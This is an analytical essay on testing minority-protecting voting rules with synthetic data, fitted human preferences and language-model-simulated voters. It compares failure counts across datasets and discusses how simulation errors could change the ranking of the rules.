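The six synthetic generators are impartial culture (IC), three Mallows models with φ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and two spatial models, one on a line and one in a square. Each generator produces 100 elections.

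Dong and colleagues had to construct part of the data even for the two datasets closest to raw human answers. Flagging answers was optional in CoVal, so an annotator who skipped that step counts as approving all four. They also dropped prompts where no annotator disapproved of any answer, and used Borda points as utilities. In the political surveys, many voters ranked only their favourites, and some approved one candidate but not another whom they ranked higher. Dong and colleagues adjusted the utilities and thresholds to remove such conflicts, and they warn that the way the surveys collected preferences may heavily influence the political results.

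### A reversal between datasets

The table gives the number of elections in which each method failed minority protection.

| Method | CoVal (319) | Synthetic (600) | Political (9) | Kidney (60) | Moral Machine (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 50 | 115 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| ARU | 12 | 3 | – | 27 | 0 |
| DSS | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MMOD | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DVC, AWVC and the combined method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

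ARU looks much safer than DSS on the synthetic data, where it fails 3 times and DSS fails 24 times. But on the kidney data, ARU fails in 27 of 60 elections and DSS in none. Dong and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their published counts. They use those counts to argue instead that methods without a guarantee of minority protection do violate it in practice.

ARU also admits an option with less than majority approval in fewer synthetic elections than DSS (3 versus 106), but it does so more often than DSS on the kidney data (41 versus 0).

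Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the datasets differ in more than the source of their preferences. The synthetic elections have 50 voters and 5 options, and the kidney elections have 301 voters and 100 options. This matters because one bad option is enough for a failure, so a method that admits more options has more chances to fail. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of options in the synthetic elections, ARU admitted 19 per cent of them (about one) when there were 5 and nearly 40 per cent (about 15) when there were 40. On the kidney data, DSS usually admits only one or two of the 100 patients.

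The CoVal results suggest that the number of options does not fully explain why ARU does worse than DSS. These elections have only four options, yet ARU still fails 12 times and DSS never does. If the two methods were equally prone to failure, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 times. Approvals probably matter here, because in 175 of the 319 elections at least one answer is approved by every annotator. DSS then admits only those answers, which nobody can block. None of the 600 synthetic elections has an option with unanimous approval.

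A cleaner test would draw 5 patients and 50 voters at random from the kidney data, keep the same rule for approvals, and compare the results with the synthetic ones. If ARU still failed more often than DSS, the number of voters and options could not be the reason.

### Six generators at the same size

The synthetic elections all have the same number of voters and options, so differences in election size do not confound the comparison of generators. The table gives failures of minority protection per 100 elections.

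| Generator | Majority threshold | DSS | ARU |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 23 | 9 | 1 |
| Mallows, φ = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mallows, φ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mallows, φ = 0.8 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial, line | 68 | 8 | 2 |
| Spatial, square | 2 | 7 | 0 |

ARU never fails more often than DSS here, so none of these generators reproduces the order found on the kidney data. The majority threshold does far worse than DSS on the line but slightly better in the square. Its drop from 68 failures on the line to 2 in the square is clear, but DSS has only 7 failures in the square, a gap of about two standard errors, so the reversal in their order is not certain.

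The failure rate is high on the line because only the two end options can come last, so voters who disapprove of one of them often agree that it is the worst. With five options, any group of more than 20 per cent of voters can block the option they all rank last, and a majority can easily approve an end option that such a group blocks. In a square, last places are usually spread over more options.

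The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. For each election, Dong and colleagues record the lowest ω* among the options that a method admits, then take the median across elections. Under IC, ARU has fewer failures than DSS but a lower median (1.43 against 1.67), so DSS protects more in a typical election but fails more often in bad ones. In the square, ARU does better on both measures, with a median of 2.63 against 1.78.

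The paper's commentary on these results says that MMOD never fails under any of the six generators, but its table shows 18 failures, 11 of them on the line.

### Profiles built from fitted preferences

The kidney and Moral Machine profiles begin with people's answers, but nobody in either dataset ranked the 100 options. The researchers computed the rankings.

For the kidney data, 301 people reported how much weight they gave each of eight patient features. Dong and colleagues created patients by drawing each feature's value uniformly between −1 and 1. A voter's utility for a patient is the sum of the patient's feature values, each multiplied by the voter's weight for that feature. For example, if a voter gives two features weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a patient with values of 0.5 and −0.9 has a utility of 0.22, and the voter approves. A patient with values of −0.1 and 0.3 has a utility of −0.02,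 and the voter disapproves.

This rule largely determines how much disapproval there is. Any patient and the patient with all the signs reversed are equally likely, and a voter approves exactly one of the two, so every voter disapproves of half the patients on average, whatever the voter's weights. The rule therefore counts someone who would accept any patient for a transplant, but thinks some should come first, as rejecting half of them.

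It also helps to explain ARU's failures. The threshold is zero for everyone, so ARU admits a patient whenever the voters' average weights give a positive utility, which also happens for half the patients on average. Among 50 or so patients, some will be only just above zero, and a united minority may be able to block at least one of them. ARU would probably fail less often with a higher threshold, even if the voters' priorities stayed the same.

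The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. For each country with enough data, Dong and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with 24 weights to its participants' choices. Each country counts as one voter, so small countries have as much influence as large ones. A minority within a country can't form a blocking group, because the fitting averages its views with those of the rest of the country.

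The options are again artificial policies, each with 24 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In all 60 elections, at least one of the 100 policies had the approval of all 137 countries. DSS therefore could not fail, and its perfect score is little evidence of how it would treat a real minority.

The researchers converted the countries' utilities into approvals in two ways. In the first, each country approves its top 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies. In the second, it approves a policy that agrees with it on more than half of the dilemmas on which it has a strong opinion, and the researchers tested three definitions of "strong". Changing the conversion rule can change which method gives more protection. The table shows the median of the lowest ω* among the admitted policies.

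| Rule for approvals | ARU | AWVC |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 2.31 | 2.21 |
| Top 30% | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Top 40% | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| Dilemmas, top 75% by strength of opinion | 1.59 | 2.02 |
| Dilemmas, top 50% | 1.89 | 1.96 |
| Dilemmas, top 25% | 1.52 | 1.93 |

ARU is slightly ahead in the first two rows and AWVC in the other four. Each row has only ten elections, so the small gaps could be chance. But the countries' weights are the same in every row, so a comparison that uses real human data can still depend on how the profiles are built. The distribution of options and the approval rule are parameters of a generator, and researchers should vary them as they would the dispersion of a Mallows model.

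### Language models in place of people

A language model can rank any number of options at little cost, including options that no person has seen. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* used such rankings to test voting rules on political statements. The researchers described 100 people to GPT-5 mini, including their occupation, religion and political views, and had it rank 100 statements as each person would.

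The way the researchers asked the model for rankings made a large difference. When the model scored every statement and the researchers sorted the scores, the 100 simulated voters produced 100 different rankings at the "low" reasoning setting, but nearly all of them roughly reversed the order in which the model saw the statements (a correlation of −0.99). When the model instead repeatedly picked its ten favourite and ten least favourite statements from those remaining, the correlation with the presentation order was 0.04. The researchers used this second method, but rankings made at the low and medium reasoning settings still had a correlation of only 0.80 with each other.

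The mix of personas can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In one experiment, the researchers compared statements by how far the strongest blocking group exceeded the size it needed, with 0 as the ideal. When the voters were progressive personas, a language model given only the topic, abortion, wrote a statement within 0.01 of the ideal in 50 per cent of cases, against 27.5 per cent for a statement picked at random from a wider pool. With conservative personas, the model's statement was never that close, while the random statement was in 42.5 per cent of cases.

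The paper found similar results on human preferences from PrefLib, including data from Polish local elections and Eurovision. This is encouraging, but the people, questions and number of options differed from those in the simulations. The results may agree because the order of the voting rules is stable across many kinds of preferences, not because the simulated voters resemble real ones.

### How simulated answers differ from human ones

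Survey researchers treat a person's answer as partly random, because it depends on what comes to mind at the time. Language models' answers often lack this randomness. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that simulated answers vary less than human ones and follow too closely from the persona's description. It cites earlier work by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer every time to several questions on which people differ.

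The correlations between simulated answers to different questions are also wrong. Two people with the same age, education and party can still differ in ways that affect their answers to many questions, such as how much they trust others. The persona doesn't record these differences, so the model has to invent them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that generative language models' answers are more strongly correlated across questions than people's are, and that a single general factor explains more of the variation. The paper also tested what it calls decision models, which give a probability for each possible answer. They came closer to the distribution of human answers on each question, but most were worse at reproducing the correlations between questions.

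Such errors can make later analysis unreliable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the simulated answers from each of 37 language models, then used each fit to predict outcomes for real people. For 20 of the 37, the predictions were worse than guessing the human average every time.

There is less evidence on minority views. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that simulated answers may distort these views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions, but it does not measure the distortion. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, describe an experiment by Yang and co-authors with 180 human voters and matching simulated voters. GPT-4 seemed to rely too much on demographic stereotypes, which would hide people whose views are unusual for their group. The order of the options also affected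 the simulated votes, and under some rules, including Borda, simulated voters produced less diverse collective results than human voters did.

### Whether the collective choice changes

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) come closest to testing voting rules on matched human and simulated voters. In *Generative AI voting*, they used data from a participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents voted on which local projects the city should fund. They gave six language models survey information about each voter, such as age, political interests and preferred kinds of project, and asked for a ballot. They then compared the simulated ballots and winning projects with the real ones, using a measure based on how many pairwise comparisons between projects matched.

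Individual ballots matched poorly, at about 6 per cent for the real vote and 28 per cent for a hypothetical vote in a survey. The figure was 84.5 per cent for American presidential elections, which had only two options. The winning projects matched much better than the ballots, though the improvement depended on the rule. Two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's, averaged 69.9 per cent. The paper gives this as 31.6 per cent higher than the usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Proportional rules tend to fund more projects, which makes a match easier, but equal shares kept an advantage of 22.8 per cent when the researchers counted only as many of its winners as the usual method had.

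These results show that replacing people with language models can change the outcome more under one rule than another, but not which rule is better. A rule that ignored the ballots and always funded the same projects would produce the same outcome for people and models. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that equal shares is stable because cheap projects need little support, so they win regardless of who votes. The language models, among them GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, are now old, and newer ones may produce better ballots.

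When the researchers asked for the same preferences in several formats, such as approvals or points, people's choices were 97.1 per cent consistent across formats. The four language models for which the paper gives averages scored between 71 and 76 per cent. If a researcher asks simulated voters for approvals to test approval voting and for rankings to test Borda, part of the difference between the rules may come from the model's inconsistency across formats. It is safer to ask once and derive both ballots from the same answer.

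### Errors that would change the order of the rules

A comparison of voting rules can still be valid when the simulation has low accuracy for individual voters. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, and the simulation gets each person wrong with probability 0.1, independently and in both directions. Support for A falls only to 58 per cent, so with enough voters the majority stays the same. But if 20 per cent of A's supporters are simulated as supporting B, and nobody switches the other way, support for A falls to 48 per cent, and adding voters won't restore the majority. Simulated voters who all come from one language model are likely to share such one-directional errors.

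A shared error changes which of two rules scores higher only if it changes how often one succeeds where the other fails. Profile Q, in which 51 voters rank ABC and 49 rank BCA, shows several ways this could happen.

**Lost variation.** If the personas don't distinguish the two groups and the model always gives the more common answer, all 100 simulated voters rank ABC. Borda then elects A, the real Condorcet winner, instead of B, so a comparison with plurality would not show that Borda fails to elect A with the real voters. The simulation also leaves out the 49 voters who rank A last, so every method that admits A would appear to respect minorities.

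Suppose a tenth of each group copies the list, returning the options in the order shown, which is always BCA. Support for BCA rises to 54.1 per cent, B becomes the Condorcet winner, and plurality and Borda both elect it. Showing each voter the options in a different random order removes the bias, and A still beats B by 50.9 to 49.1 per cent in expectation.

**Agreeing too readily.** Suppose simulated voters with the utilities used for Q above rate everything 0.3 too high but keep the threshold of 0.6. Their rankings are unchanged, so plurality and Borda give the same results. But the voters now also approve their second choices, so B has unanimous approval. DSS switches from A to B and no longer fails. ARU, which succeeded before, now fails because it admits A as well as B, even though 49 voters still disapprove of A.

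**Excess correlation.** If one general factor explains too much of the simulated answers, voters who really differ on several issues will appear to lie along a single line. In the synthetic elections of Dong and colleagues, the majority threshold failed in 2 per cent of elections when voters were placed in a square and 68 per cent when they were placed on a line. Correlation may not explain the whole increase, because the approvals may also differ between the two models. Still, too much correlation in the simulated answers could make a fairly safe method look dangerous.

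Other errors are harmless for some methods. If every voter's ratings shrink towards the middle of the scale by the same proportion, each voter's ranking and the candidate with the highest total stay the same. Only methods with a fixed threshold for approval are affected. A test of simulated voters should therefore check the features that the methods under comparison use, not only whether the average answer to each question matches the human average.

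### A direct test

No published study appears to have scored the same voting rules on the preferences of a group of people and of simulated versions of them, over the same options, and checked whether the rules rank in the same order. Such a study would also need preferences from a second human sample of the same size. *Probable but Not Valid* recommends this second sample for survey comparisons, because two groups of people also differ by chance. If the ranking of the rules changed no more between people and simulations than between the two human groups, the simulation would be good enough for that comparison, even if many individual simulated answers were wrong.

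*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses another baseline that would be useful here, a simple predictor based only on people's demographics. Majumdar and colleagues trained a similar predictor, a small neural network, on voters' characteristics, and it matched both the human ballots and the winning projects slightly better than the language models did. If such a simple predictor also reproduced the ranking of voting rules obtained from human ballots, there would be little reason to use a language model.

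CoVal would be a natural place to start, since it already contains people's rankings of AI answers and their judgements of which answers are unacceptable. With 319 elections, a study could detect large reversals such as the one between ARU and DSS. If exactly one of the two methods succeeds in 10 per cent of elections, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.8 percentage points, so detecting smaller differences would require more prompts.
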